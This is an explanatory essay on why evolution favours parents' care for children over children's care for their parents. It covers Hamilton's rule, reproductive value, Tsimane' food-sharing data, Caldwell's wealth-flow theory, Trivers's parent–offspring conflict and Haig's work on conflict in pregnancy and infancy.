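# Parent–offspring conflict and the evolutionary basis of children's care for their parents

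## What filial care is and why evolution makes it a puzzle

Filial care is the help that grown children give their parents, such as shopping, cooking, lifts, money, company, and nursing in the last years of life. Evolutionary biology can easily explain why parents look after their children, but it is much harder to explain why children later look after their parents. A parent and a child are equally related to each other, yet most care in families goes from the older to the younger. When children do care for a parent, that parent is often past having children, so the care seems to bring the carer no descendants.

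People still give this care almost everywhere. Arnot and Mace (2021), in *An evolutionary perspective on kin care directed up the generations*, describe care for elderly parents as a norm across cultures, including hunter-gatherer societies, which many religions and moral codes prescribe and some countries enforce by law. The norm alone doesn't explain why so many societies adopted it or why people follow it when they have to give something up. *Filial Maturity and Caregiving to Aging Parents* describes middle-aged adults as divided between their own parents and their own children, and time spent on one generation is unavailable for the other.

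### Relatedness and inclusive fitness

The modern theory of care among relatives starts with *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), by the British biologist W. D. Hamilton. Earlier mathematical models of natural selection mostly counted only an individual's own offspring, which was enough to account for parental care. Hamilton reasoned that a gene that makes a parent give food to its young can spread because each of the young has a one-half chance of carrying the same gene. But a brother or sister has that chance too. In Hamilton's view, the tie between parent and offspring is special only in its closeness and "a certain fundamental asymmetry".

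Relatedness, written *r*, is the chance that a gene in one individual is also in another by recent common descent. A person carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent. For any two relatives, *r* is the probability that they share both copies by descent plus half the probability that they share exactly one. A parent and child always share exactly one copy, so *r* is 1/2. Full siblings share both copies a quarter of the time and one copy half the time, so *r* is 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2. Half-siblings have an *r* of 1/4, as do a grandparent and grandchild, and first cousins have an *r* of 1/8.

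These fractions measure relatedness, which is how much more alike two individuals are genetically than average members of the population, so genes that everybody carries don't count (Gardner, 2015, *Hamilton's Rule*). That is why the fractions can be small even though humans share nearly all their genes with chimpanzees.

A mother and daughter are related to each other by 1/2, so relatedness alone cannot explain why care goes mainly from parents to offspring.

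Inclusive fitness is an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, each effect weighted by relatedness (*r*). Hamilton calculated it in two steps. The first takes the number of adult offspring an individual actually produces and removes the effects of others' help or harm. The second adds the individual's own effects on others' reproduction, each multiplied by the relevant *r*. For example, if a woman raises three children, one of whom survives only because her brother supplies food, and her own help allows her sister to raise two extra children, her inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + (1/2 × 2) = 3. The child her brother saved is subtracted from her total because it counts toward his, at half weight, and would otherwise be counted twice.

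### Hamilton's rule, and what happens when the relative is old

From this way of counting comes a condition that biologists now call Hamilton's rule, a name that Eric Charnov gave it in 1977. Selection favours helping a relative when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper, both in units of reproduction. Helping a full sibling therefore pays only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. If a man gives up the chance of one child so that his sister can raise two more, the two sides are equal (1/2 × 2 = 1) and selection is indifferent. If she can raise three more, the left side is 1.5 and a gene for such help will tend to spread. For a half-sibling the benefit must exceed four times the cost, and for a cousin eight times.

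If the recipient is an aged mother instead of a sister, relatedness is still 1/2. But she will have no more children whatever help she gets, so on the simplest reading *b* is zero. The product of *r* and *b* is then also zero, and any cost to the daughter exceeds it. This would be true even if *r* were 1, as it is between identical twins. The difficulty therefore lies in *b*, which depends on age.

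Biologists measure this dependence with reproductive value, the future reproduction expected of an individual of a given age and sex. *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees* defines it slightly more widely, as the expected contribution of an individual of a given class to the population's future gene pool. A woman's reproductive value is moderate at birth, because some girls die before they can have children. It peaks around the start of the childbearing years and falls to zero at menopause. Men's reproductive value has no such sharp end, but Arnot and Mace point out that an older man's partner is likely to be about his own age, so he too is unlikely to have more children. A meal therefore preserves nearly all of a reproductive life if it keeps a five-year-old alive, but little or none if it keeps a parent of seventy-five alive.

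By the same reasoning, old animals are likely to help others. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, observed that an animal that has definitely finished reproducing has no reproduction of its own left to gain or lose. Its *c* is therefore zero, and selection should favour helping neighbours that are even slightly related to it. Hamilton's rule thus explains fairly well why old people help the young, but it makes it more puzzling why the young help the old.

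Hamilton's founding papers did not address children's care for their parents. The model in the first paper describes organisms that reproduce once, at the end of a fixed period, so it has to assume that an individual has no effect on its parents' fitness. In the second paper, Hamilton argued that the principle should also hold for overlapping generations, though he offered this as a reasonable extension and not a proof. J. B. S. Haldane had discussed whether a gene for risking one's life to save a drowning child could spread, and Hamilton noted that this raises the problem of whether a gene lost in an adult is worth more or less than one lost in a child. He left that problem, along with parental care, for separate treatment.

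### Where a solution could lie

Setting *b* to zero takes a narrow view of what a parent can still do. A parent of fifty may still be able to reproduce. Discover's *the genetical evolution of social behaviour ii*, a commentary on the second paper, notes that the theory allows offspring in a long-lived species to sacrifice themselves for a parent who would go on to produce many more siblings. A parent who is past reproduction may still raise the reproduction of others, such as by minding or feeding grandchildren. Reproductive value in the strict sense excludes such help because it counts only a person's own expected births.

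*The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) separates three ideas that people often confuse. Kin selection is a process in which interaction between genetic relatives affects the direction of evolutionary change. Hamilton's rule is a mathematical condition for a trait to increase under selection. Inclusive fitness, as Hamilton meant it, is a property of an individual organism. Critics of the theory accept that kin selection happens but object to Hamilton's rule and the concept of inclusive fitness.

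They have a point about the rule. In its most general form, where statistical regression supplies the values of *r*, *b* and *c*, it is close to a tautology. Birch compares it to the statement that whoever wins at least 270 electoral votes becomes president of the United States, which describes one result in two ways. The general rule can't be used to predict evolution, because anyone who knows its terms exactly can already calculate the change directly. Versions with stronger assumptions do yield predictions. Birch thinks the general rule is good for sorting explanations. If a trait has spread, then either relatives gained enough to make up for the actor's loss, or the actor gained over its own lifetime, or both happened, or a process other than selection among organisms was responsible, such as drift, migration, mutation or a change of environment.

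Filial care fits this scheme, and its explanation depends heavily on who receives the benefit. Suppose that a woman feeds her widowed mother, and the mother minds children. If they are the woman's own children, the help adds to her own reproduction, and over her lifetime the care may not reduce it at all, in which case *c* is negative. If they are her sister's children, the care reduces the woman's own reproduction and increases a relative's, so the explanation must depend on *r* and *b*. If the mother minds no children, an explanation by selection must find the gain at some other time or in some other effect of the same trait. For example, a capacity for strong bonds might help so much in infancy, when a child without a protector dies, that the gain far outweighs any reproduction lost through caring for a parent fifty years later. Selection would act on the capacity's total effect over a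 lifetime.

Inclusive fitness can be calculated only if each individual's reproduction can be split into separate amounts, each due to a single helper, and added up. This is not always possible in families. If two brothers both bring food to their mother, and either one's food would have kept her alive, there is no single right way to credit each brother with a share of the grandchildren she then helps to raise. Birch concedes to the critics that such additivity is unlikely to hold exactly in real populations. He argues that it holds approximately when selection is weak in a particular way, and that Hamilton had independent reasons to think selection of this kind builds complex adaptations. Any precise sum for filial care therefore calls for caution, but the puzzle remains, because it arises from a benefit that appears to be missing altogether.

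### Two kinds of "why"

Biologists distinguish the ultimate explanation of a behaviour, which is why selection favoured it, from the proximate explanation, which is how feelings, hormones or learning produce it in an individual. Very few people think about their inclusive fitness before they care for a parent. What a daughter thinks or feels when she sits up with her father is part of the proximate explanation, which the discussion so far has not covered.

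The terms come from a 1961 paper by the biologist Ernst Mayr, who used the example of a warbler that left his place in New Hampshire for the south on the night of 25 August. One explanation for its departure is what was happening in and around the bird at the time. Another is that its ancestors migrated and reproduced successfully. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* stresses, in its account of Mayr, that the second explanation does not require the warbler to have any goal, including the goal of reproducing.

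Unlike a warbler, a daughter has reasons for what she does, but the same lesson applies to her. She may act from love even though selection shaped her capacity for it. Her love is not a disguised calculation about genes, and she need not make such a calculation, even unconsciously. The evolutionary account, if it is correct, explains how humans came to love their parents.

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen refined Mayr's pair in 1963 into four questions, which Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen’s four questions*, groups as two proximate and two evolutionary. Applied to the daughter's care, the questions are roughly these. What happens in her body and mind when she sees that her father needs help? How did she come to respond this way, through childhood and after? What did such care contribute to survival or reproduction in the past? What older behaviour, in earlier humans or other primates, did it develop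 from? Fully answering one question leaves the other three open. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, call the scheme the standard analytical tool of evolutionary anthropology and behavioural ecology. They repeat Tinbergen's main lesson, that many apparent disagreements disappear once the parties notice they are answering different questions.

Critics of the term "ultimate" object that it suggests something deeper or more important, and Mayr himself later preferred "evolutionary". Laland and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, would drop the word because it groups a behaviour's function with its evolutionary history. They still consider the distinctions themselves vital, and hold that nobody should treat a proximate explanation as a rival to an evolutionary one.

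An ultimate and a proximate account of filial care can both be true, but two ultimate accounts can conflict, and so can two proximate ones. Evidence about one kind of account can also bear on the other. If selection favoured care for parents because useful parents repaid it, we would expect people's feelings to depend to some degree on how useful a parent is. If the care is a late effect of a bond that evolved for infancy, it should follow the strength of that bond, whether or not the parent can still help.

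"Altruism" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In Hamilton's theory, an act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's own reproduction and raises someone else's, whatever the motive. In economics and psychology, altruism means being motivated by concern for another person's welfare. A son who pays his mother's rent purely for her sake is altruistic in the psychological sense, but not in Hamilton's if she looks after his children in return and he has more children as a result.

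### The accounts on offer

Four accounts of filial care deserve serious attention, and they do not all answer the same question. The first two are ultimate accounts, meaning that they address why care evolved. The first combines kin selection with conflict. It includes Robert Trivers's 1974 theory that selection favours somewhat different things in parents and in offspring, so that some care, and some refusal of it, reflects interests that only partly overlap. The second is repayment by useful elders. Garay, Számadó and colleagues (2018) propose in *Caring for parents* that support for parents past childbearing could spread because those parents help grandchildren to survive.

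The attachment account is mainly proximate. Attachment is a lasting emotional bond to a particular person whose presence gives security and whose loss causes distress. On this view, the child's bond persists into adulthood and moves the grown child to protect the parent. The last account comes from economics and concerns motive. Children help either because they care how their parents fare or in exchange for something received or expected, such as childcare, money or an inheritance.

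AI systems do not reproduce as organisms do and have no genetic relatives, so they lack the reproductive interests behind parent–offspring conflict. They have also had no infancy in which natural selection could have favoured a bond to a protector. Hamilton's rule cannot establish whether some other process could give them interests opposed to those of their makers, or a motive that works like filial attachment.

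## Why selection favours care for children over care for parents

A woman is as closely related to her mother as to her son, so if selection favours caring for the son, the reason must be how much care raises the recipient's fitness or how much it lowers the helper's. Both effects change with age, and for most of adult life both change in ways that favour caring for the child.

### The same act with two recipients

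Suppose that a woman can do something that raises one person's chance of living through the year by ten percentage points. She can do it for her ten-year-old son or for her seventy-year-old mother. Assume that the son, if he lives, can expect to have three children, after allowing for the chance that he dies before having them. The mother can expect none and, for the moment, gives no help to her grandchildren. These figures are invented, but the method is general. The carer's gain is relatedness times the rise in survival times the recipient's reproductive value:

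- for the son, 1/2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15;
- for the mother, 1/2 × 0.1 × 0 = 0.

Gains and losses here are counted in the carer's own children. Selection favours helping the son as long as the woman loses less than 0.15 of a child by doing so, and it doesn't favour helping the mother if there is any loss at all. Even if the help turned certain death into certain survival, the gain would be 1.5 for the son and still zero for the mother. If the woman can help only one of them and helps her mother, she forgoes the 0.15 she would have gained through her son.

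The benefit of caring for a parent shrinks gradually as the parent ages. Caring for a mother of forty-two who could still expect to have 0.3 more children on average would give the carer a benefit of 1/2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015, a tenth of the figure for the son. This would double if the carer's father also fathered those children, because his reproduction would rise too.

In real life the same act rarely does equal good at every age. Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015), in *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, add a second asymmetry, in the ability to produce food. Human children take many years to learn to feed themselves, so an extra meal helps them a great deal. A skilled adult produces more than he or she can usefully eat, and so loses little by giving a meal away. Food should therefore flow from older relatives to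 younger ones even before anyone's remaining reproduction is considered.

Need and future reproduction both favour feeding children, but they conflict for the very old. A frail woman who can no longer dig or fish may need a meal as badly as a child does, so need alone would favour feeding her. Feeding her has no evolutionary benefit only because she will not reproduce again.

Some old evidence suggests that people expect grief to follow reproductive value. In *Human Grief*, Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989) asked people to judge how intensely parents would grieve for sons and daughters who died at different ages. The ratings followed the children's reproductive value more closely than their age, and they fitted the reproductive values of !Kung women in southern Africa better than those of the British Columbians among whom the researchers worked. Because the parents were imagined, the ratings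 show what people believe about grief, not how much bereaved parents feel.

### Hamilton's 1966 result

Hamilton set aside the question of age in his founding papers. Two years later, in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (Hamilton, 1966), he took up the closely related question of why bodies deteriorate. He worked out how much a small change in survival at a given age alters fitness, and found that a change of the same form always affects fitness at least as much if it comes earlier in life.

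Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, set out the formula. The strength of selection on survival at age *x* is proportional to

*s*(*x*) = Σ e^(−*gy*) *l*(*y*) *m*(*y*), summed over all ages *y* later than *x*.

Here *l*(*y*) is the chance that a newborn survives to age *y*, and *m*(*y*) is the number of offspring born to an individual of that age. The population's growth rate is *g* (usually written *r*, which here would be confused with relatedness). The term containing *g* gives later births less weight in a growing population, where each one makes up a smaller share of the population. When population size is constant, this term equals 1 and drops out.

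The sum covers only births still to come. Before the first age of reproduction, this includes every birth, so *s* equals 1. During the reproductive years, *s* falls as fewer births remain, and after the last birth it is zero. *The fitness differential*, a thesis chapter on measures of selection, explains that later events cannot affect contributions an organism has already made.

The fall is steep among hunter-gatherers. Davison and Gurven (2022), in *The importance of elders*, estimate that hunter-gatherers have 37% of their direct contributions through fertility still ahead of them at thirty and only 8% at forty. If we use those shares to approximate *s*, a gene that improves survival at forty has about a twelfth of the effect of one that improves it equally at ten.

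Hamilton's *s* resembles reproductive value, but it is calculated from birth and applies to a gene that changes everyone's survival at a certain age, whereas reproductive value applies to an individual already alive at that age. A ten-year-old has a higher reproductive value than a newborn, but *s* is 1 for both. Reproductive value is the right measure for the worked example because the choice is which living individual to feed. After the age of last birth, both quantities are zero, so the distinction no longer matters.

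Hamilton's 1966 paper was about ageing, but its reasoning also applies to care for parents. If a woman of seventy will have no more children and does not help anyone else have them, selection does not favour a gene that keeps her alive by strengthening her arteries. For the same reason, it does not favour a gene that keeps her alive by making her daughter care for her, which also takes the daughter's time and energy.

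Hamilton concluded that ageing was inevitable, but Baudisch (2005), in *Hamilton's indicators of the force of selection*, showed that other ways of modelling a mutation's effect give measures of selection's force that can rise with age. This weakens the claim that every organism must age, but it doesn't show that selection favours care for the old, because better survival still cannot add to reproduction that has ended. Human longevity is harder to reconcile with the classical theory. Davison and Gurven point out that the theory does not explain why women commonly live for decades after menopause, and argue that elders contribute indirectly, through the food and knowledge they pass to younger relatives. If so, the zero in the worked example is too low for some mothers.

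### How the Tsimane' share food

To test the theory, researchers need to know who feeds whom, at what ages, and how much. Hooper and colleagues recorded this among the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of lowland Bolivia who hunt, fish, gather and grow crops. The study covered 1,254 people in 8 communities for an average of 14 months. About twice a week, interviewers asked each family what food its members had produced in the previous two days, who had eaten it, and who had received some of it raw. The researchers then calculated net transfers, the calories a person gave to a relative minus the calories they received from that relative.

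Food went mainly to the young. Averaged over all adult ages, mothers gave their children a net 177 calories a day and fathers gave 1,107. Net giving peaked when parents were in their thirties, at 1,042 calories a day for mothers and 1,737 for fathers. These figures exaggerate the difference between mothers' and fathers' contributions, because the study did not count breast milk or the work of preparing food. Grandmothers gave their grandchildren a mean of 117 calories a day and grandfathers gave 223. Children under twelve received food from grandparents even when both parents lived in the community.

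There were also signs of food moving from children to parents. Mothers in their sixties tended to receive more from their children than they gave, but the difference was statistically significant only for mothers in their seventies (*p* = 0.03). Fathers in their sixties were still giving significant amounts, and in their seventies their balance was indistinguishable from zero. Sons in their early twenties gave their parents a net 278 calories a day (*p* = 0.03), but from the mid-twenties onward the balance was close to zero.

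A *p*-value of 0.03 means that, if there were no true flow, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 3% of the time. Hooper and colleagues tested many combinations of age, sex and relationship, so a few such results could be due to chance. The downward flows are much better established than the upward ones.

The food young men give their parents may still fit the kin-selection view. Parents of a man of twenty-two often have younger children at home, and whatever he brings leaves more for his brothers and sisters. Hooper and colleagues similarly found, when they compared whole households, that older parents who still had many dependants tended to receive food from grown children with fewer.

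The household comparison also tested a more specific prediction. Hamilton's rule multiplies benefit by relatedness, so a household's need should attract food from close relatives and have little effect on how much others give. The researchers defined need as the calories a household ate minus the calories it produced, and examined 3,279 pairs of households. Need by itself had no significant effect on net transfers, but need multiplied by relatedness had a clear effect. The more closely two households were related, the more strongly food moved from the one with a surplus to the one with a deficit. Parents' households gave those of their grown children a mean of 150 calories a day, and older siblings' households gave those of younger siblings 113. More distant relatives gave about 47, which was not significantly different from zero. Unrelated households gave 49, which was significantly different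 from zero.

This is good evidence for the theory, because neither of its two parts, relatedness and need, predicts the pattern alone. Relatedness is symmetrical, so it doesn't predict which way food will go between two relatives, and a rule of feeding the hungry would ignore kinship. However, the study didn't count descendants, so it cannot show that the food transfers raised anyone's reproduction. It also didn't measure nursing, company or housework, which make up much of filial care.

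Which households give resources and which receive them also depends on how people live. Among the Ache, foragers of Paraguay, young families appear to produce a surplus, while families with parents in their forties and fifties appear to run a deficit. Hooper and colleagues suggest that the Ache have fewer children early in adulthood or produce less when they are older, and expect transfers to differ accordingly.

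### Caldwell's claim that wealth flowed upward

The demographer John Caldwell had proposed nearly the reverse. In the 1970s he was trying to explain why birth rates stay high in some societies and fall in others. He argued in *Toward a restatement of demographic transition theory* that parents behave rationally in both, because the net flow of wealth between generations determines whether they benefit from having as many children as possible or as few as possible. In his account, children in traditional societies give their parents more than they receive, and birth rates fall once this flow reverses. His later *A Theory of Fertility* counts services and status as well as goods, describes much of the flow as going to the patriarch, and treats the extended family as a form of security in old age.

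Kaplan (1994), in *Evolutionary and wealth flows theories of fertility*, tested Caldwell's claim that care flowed upward in most human societies against the kin-selection view that it flows downward. The data came from Paraguay and Peru and covered the Ache and two peoples who combine foraging with gardening, the Piro and the Machiguenga. Children in these groups ate more than they produced until they were about eighteen or twenty, whereas Caldwell's theory implied that they should be net producers because their families were large. Avila and Lehmann, in *Life history evolution and uninvadable mortality schedules*, cite Kaplan's work for this long deficit and for the finding that people continue to give away substantial resources after they stop reproducing.

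Later evidence mostly supports Kaplan. *Fertility Theory*, an encyclopedia article on Caldwell's idea, reports that tests have not found children to be net providers in high-fertility settings. Davison and Gurven compared the average age at which people produce food with the average age at which they eat it. Among the hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers they sampled, the average age of production was about a decade higher, so food moved from older people to younger ones. In chimpanzees the gap was only 2.6 years.

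Caldwell (2005) conceded in *On net intergenerational wealth flows* that children's farm work may not quite cover what they consume, though he added that much depends on how far into adulthood they continue to work for their parents. He also objected that researchers had mixed hunter-gatherers, who work relatively few hours, with farmers, who work longer ones. This is a fair point against generalising from the Ache, but a weaker one against the Tsimane', who farm as well as forage. Still, the Tsimane' are not peasants whose fathers control the land, and Caldwell's argument was closer to being about peasant families of that kind.

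His best remaining argument is that the insurance value of children was almost unlimited before there were other ways to save for old age. The average flow of calories cannot refute this, because parents may give more than they ever get back and still depend on their children in a bad year or at the end of life. But insurance explains only why parents want children, and it assumes that the children will help. It does not explain why grown children help a parent who has nothing more to give them, which Hamilton's rule makes difficult to explain.

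### The care that remains unexplained

The kin-selection view explains the direction of most help in families and much of its size. It also explains some upward help, such as food for a parent who is still raising the giver's siblings. On this view, children repay what they receive by helping the next generation. In Avila and Lehmann's model, a person produces as much energy as he or she consumes over an expected lifetime, so the deficit of childhood is balanced by a later surplus that goes to others. For simplicity, such models usually treat giver and receiver as genetically identical, which overstates how readily selection favours help between parent and child.

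The simple form of Hamilton's rule predicts that grown children should give nothing to an old mother who provides little help. In *Social and Economic Underpinnings of Human Biodemography*, Hooper, Gurven and Kaplan (2014) propose that kinship motivates the net downward flow within families, while reciprocity separately supports exchange in both directions. Yet Tsimane' mothers in their later sixties and seventies receive an estimated net 474 calories a day from their grown children, while giving about 50 to their grandchildren. The estimate is uncertain, and these women may be helping in ways that a calorie count misses.

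## Trivers's theory of conflict between parents and offspring

The examples so far applied Hamilton's rule to the person who gives help. In 1974 the American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers also applied it to the one who receives help. A mother is related by 1/2 to each of her young, so relatedness gives her no reason to favour one over another. Each of the young is related by 1 to itself but usually by 1/2 at most to its brothers and sisters. Selection therefore favours offspring that take more from their mother than it favours her giving them. Biologists call this difference parent–offspring conflict.

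### From Hamilton's rule to a zone of conflict

Trivers analyzed the conflict in terms of parental investment, which he defined as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving but lowers the parent's ability to invest in others. The usual example is nursing, where another week of milk raises a calf's expected reproductive success by *B* and lowers its mother's future reproductive success by *C*.

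Any gene in the mother has a one-half chance of being in this calf and the same chance of being in a later one. If nursing has a benefit *B* to this calf and a cost *C* to later ones, the mother gains *B*/2 and loses *C*/2. Selection on mothers therefore favours nursing as long as *B* > *C*. The calf gains the full *B*, but a gene in it has only a chance *r* of being in a later sibling, so selection on calves favours more nursing as long as *B* > *rC*. For full siblings, *r* is 1/2, and the calf gains from more milk until the cost is twice the benefit.

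The two conditions conflict when

*r* < *B*/*C* < 1.

With full siblings, this zone runs from 1/2 to 1. Mother and calf both gain from continued nursing above the zone and from stopping below it. If the mother's later young have a different father, *r* is 1/4 and the zone runs from 1/4 to 1. Most species fall between these cases. Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2000), in *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?*, give the relatedness of one mother's young as (1 + *s*)/4, where *s* is the chance that two of them share a father. If half of the pairs share a father, relatedness is 3/8.

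The ratio *B*/*C* changes as the calf grows, so the zone of conflict is a period of time. Suppose that the ratio is 2 just after birth and falls by 0.1 a week as the calf learns to graze and drinks more milk. The mother does best to stop nursing after ten weeks, when the ratio reaches 1. The calf does best to continue until fifteen weeks if its future siblings will be full siblings, and until seventeen and a half weeks if they will be half-siblings. The theory predicts conflict over weaning between the time when the mother does best to stop and the time when the calf does.

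Trivers applied the same arithmetic to how children treat their siblings, and from there to moral teaching, which is a separate subject.

### How much to give at each moment

Mother and calf also have different interests on any single day of nursing, because the first litre of milk does a calf more good than the tenth. Suppose that *x* units of investment give the offspring a benefit of 10 ln(1 + *x*), where ln is the natural logarithm, and cause a loss of *x* to the parent's other offspring. As *x* increases, the benefit grows more and more slowly, while the loss grows at a constant rate.

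The parent's best amount is reached when the last unit adds as much benefit as cost. An extra unit adds a benefit of about 10/(1 + *x*) and a cost of 1, so 10/(1 + *x*) = 1 and *x* = 9. An offspring with full siblings counts only half the cost, so 10/(1 + *x*) = 1/2 and *x* = 19. An offspring with half-siblings counts only a quarter of the cost, so 10/(1 + *x*) = 1/4 and *x* = 39.

| Units given | Benefit to this offspring | Cost to other offspring | Parent's net gain | Offspring's net gain, full siblings | Offspring's net gain, half-siblings |
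|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23.0 | 9 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| 19 | 30.0 | 19 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 25.2 |
| 39 | 36.9 | 39 | −2.1 | 17.4 | 27.1 |

With full siblings, if the parent gives the amount that is best for the offspring rather than the amount that is best for itself, the offspring gains about 1.9 and the parent loses about 3.1. A parent that gives 39 units would have done better to give nothing. Both gain from the first nine units, however, so the theory describes a dispute over how much more the parent should give, within a relationship that benefits both.

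### Crying and regression as tactics

A calf or a baby is too small to take milk from its mother by force, so Trivers argued that selection would favour psychological means, of which crying is the most familiar. An infant feels its own hunger but its mother has to guess at it, so she wastes less milk if she responds to crying, and selection favours responding. An infant that cries somewhat more than its hunger warrants can then get more milk than is best for the mother to give. This in turn favours mothers who discount some of the crying.

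Trivers gave a similar explanation for regression, in which a child under stress behaves like a younger one. A given amount of care usually benefits a younger child more, so a four-year-old who starts to cling and talk like a baby when a sibling arrives resembles a child for whom care has a higher ratio of benefit to cost. The parent can't safely ignore this behaviour, because sometimes the child really is ill or frightened. The child need not intend to deceive the parent and may feel as helpless as it looks.

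### Whether parents must win

In the same year, the American zoologist Richard Alexander argued that parents would prevail. In *The evolution of social behavior*, he presented his idea of parental manipulation, that selection favours parents who make their offspring serve the parents' own reproduction. *Parent-Offspring Conflict and Manipulation* (2013) explains that a main application of the idea was to insect societies, where workers help to raise their mother's young instead of breeding. Alexander doubted that kin selection acting on the offspring was the main cause of these societies.

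The first of his two arguments was genetic. If a gene makes a child take too much from its parents, then when that child becomes a parent, its own children will inherit the gene and take too much from it. He reasoned that such a child leaves fewer descendants in the long run. Richard Dawkins replied in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that this cost is real but not decisive.

Dawkins's reply can be checked with a model by Bergstrom and Bergstrom, a biologist and an economist, in which a ewe has one lamb in each of two years. Suppose that a gene makes first-born lambs nurse longer, which raises their chance of survival by 10 percentage points and lowers the second-born's by 15. A ewe whose first-born carries the gene raises 0.05 fewer surviving lambs on average. But half of the lambs that carry the gene are first-born, and their chance of survival rises by 0.10. The other half are second-born. If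 the lambs are full siblings, only half of these second-born carriers have an older sibling with the gene, so their chance of survival falls by 0.075 on average. The average gain across all carriers is therefore (0.10 − 0.075)/2 = 0.0125, and the gene spreads. Alexander was right that greedy lambs grow up to have greedy lambs, but the term *rC* already includes that loss. Alexander accepted Dawkins's point in 1979.

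Alexander also argued that parents are bigger and stronger and can enforce what suits them. (The economist Gary Becker's "rotten-kid theorem", also from 1974, rests on a similar claim about the parent's control of money.) Dawkins answered that offspring know their own condition and can mislead parents about it. The biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that a young animal can blackmail its mother by screaming, which attracts predators, until she feeds it.

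Geoffrey Parker and Mark Macnair replied with a series of formal models in 1978 and 1979. They found that genes that made offspring demand more than was best for the parent could spread. They then let parents in the models evolve to respond less to these demands. The typical result was a compromise in which offspring received more than was best for the parent but less than was best for themselves, and begging used up some of what they gained.

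Bergstrom and Bergstrom modelled Alexander's case with Zahavi's threat included. A first-born lamb inherits a weaning age and, if its mother refuses it milk before then, bleats until a predator eats it. Between rational players this threat would be empty, since the lamb gains nothing by dying, but the lamb in the model carries it out because its bleating is a fixed response.

The outcome of the conflict depends on where the genes lie on the chromosomes. If separate, unlinked genes control what lambs demand and what ewes offer, and mutations arise one at a time, any weaning age between the ewe's optimum and the lamb's is stable. A lamb dies if it demands more than its mother offers, so neither can gain by changing alone.

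If the two genes are so close together that offspring always inherit them as a unit, only the ewe's optimum is stable. A rare pair of genes might make lambs accept whatever they get and make ewes stop nursing at the time that is best for the ewe. Half of a carrier's first-borns do not inherit the pair, so they bleat and die. The ewe may therefore raise fewer lambs than her neighbours, but the lambs she loses do not carry the pair, and it spreads among those that survive.

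This vindicates Alexander, but on a condition that probably seldom holds, because behaviour in infancy and motherhood is likely to depend on many genes scattered across the chromosomes. If the genes are unlinked, such a pair could invade only if the mother's optimum yielded more than twice as many surviving young as the existing arrangement. A parent's greater size does not by itself determine the outcome of the conflict.

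### The extent of a conflict and its resolution

The zoologist Charles Godfray separated two questions that people in this dispute had tended to merge. The first is how far what is best for the parent differs from what is best for the offspring, a gap he called the battleground. The second is how much the offspring actually gets, which is the resolution of the conflict. Trivers's inequality gives only the size of the gap. In the worked example, it gives the limits of 9 and 19 but doesn't predict whether the offspring will receive 9, 14 or 19.

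*Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* uses the definition from game theory, in which a conflict is resolved when each party does the best it can given what the other does. Their interests need not coincide, and both may still be harmed by the conflict, for instance through wasted begging.

Models of how the conflict is resolved differ over who controls the food. *Resource allocation is determined by both parents and offspring* divides them into models of honest signalling, in which parents choose whom to feed, and models of scramble competition, in which parents passively feed whichever offspring provides the strongest stimulus. *Juvenile honest food solicitation and parental investment as a life history strategy* reports that needier offspring generally beg harder, although begging should be a poor guide to hunger if offspring gain by exaggerating. Honest-signalling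 models try to explain this by proposing that begging itself lowers a chick's fitness. A hungry chick gains more from a mouthful than a full one does, so it can beg harder and still benefit, and the parent can judge hunger from the effort. Biologists still dispute whether the assumptions behind this explanation hold.

Tests have supported the theory to different degrees, depending on which of Godfray's questions they addressed. According to *Antagonistic Parent-Offspring Co-Adaptation* (2010), experiments overall supported the main predictions about conflict resolution, but the models are static and miss how the behaviour of parents and offspring evolves together.

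### Pregnancy

About thirty years ago, the biologist David Haig applied Trivers's reasoning to pregnancy. Mother and fetus share an interest in a successful pregnancy, but not in how much the fetus takes from her. According to *Nausea, vomiting and conflict in pregnancy*, the fetus and placenta release hormones into the mother's blood, and selection on the fetus favours raising her blood sugar and blood pressure, within limits, because this increases birth weight. Selection on the mother favours responses that counteract any excess.

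On this view, some disorders of pregnancy arise when the balance between the two fails. In *Medical, ethical and personal dimensions of parent–offspring conflicts*, Crespi (2014) counts among them gestational diabetes, restricted fetal growth and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition marked by high blood pressure, and criticizes medical researchers and clinicians for largely ignoring the idea. *Pre-eclampsia and maternal–fetal conflict* notes that pre-eclampsia is common only in humans, whose placenta invades the mother's tissue more deeply than that of any other mammal. This is consistent with a conflict over how deeply the placenta invades, but a single unusual species isn't enough to establish the cause.

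The physiological evidence was also indirect for a long time. In 2023, *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism is a critical function* noted that researchers still lacked direct evidence that placental hormones or imprinted genes (genes that are active or silent depending on which parent they came from) manipulate a mother's resources. The study itself identifies such manipulation as a function of one imprinted gene, *Igf2*.

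At least one conflict-based explanation of pregnancy sickness has failed, the idea that nausea is worst when an embryo of borderline quality sends especially strong hormonal signals to avoid rejection. *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness* finds no support for this mechanism, and women with less viable embryos do not have more nausea, contrary to what the idea predicts. The review is more favourable to the idea that fetal signals and maternal resistance escalated over evolutionary time. The candidate signal is the hormone GDF15, whose expression appears to have increased more than a hundredfold in the lineage of Old World monkeys, apes and humans. This version is harder to test because it does not require a visible contest in any particular pregnancy.

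### Why babies wake at night

Haig (2014), in *Troubled sleep*, extended the argument to infancy by reviving a proposal by Nicholas Blurton Jones and da Costa. Frequent suckling, especially at night, delays the return of a mother's fertility. A baby that wakes to suckle therefore postpones the birth of the next sibling, with whom it would have to share her care. Haig argued that selection favoured waking because the best interval between births is longer for the infant than for the mother.

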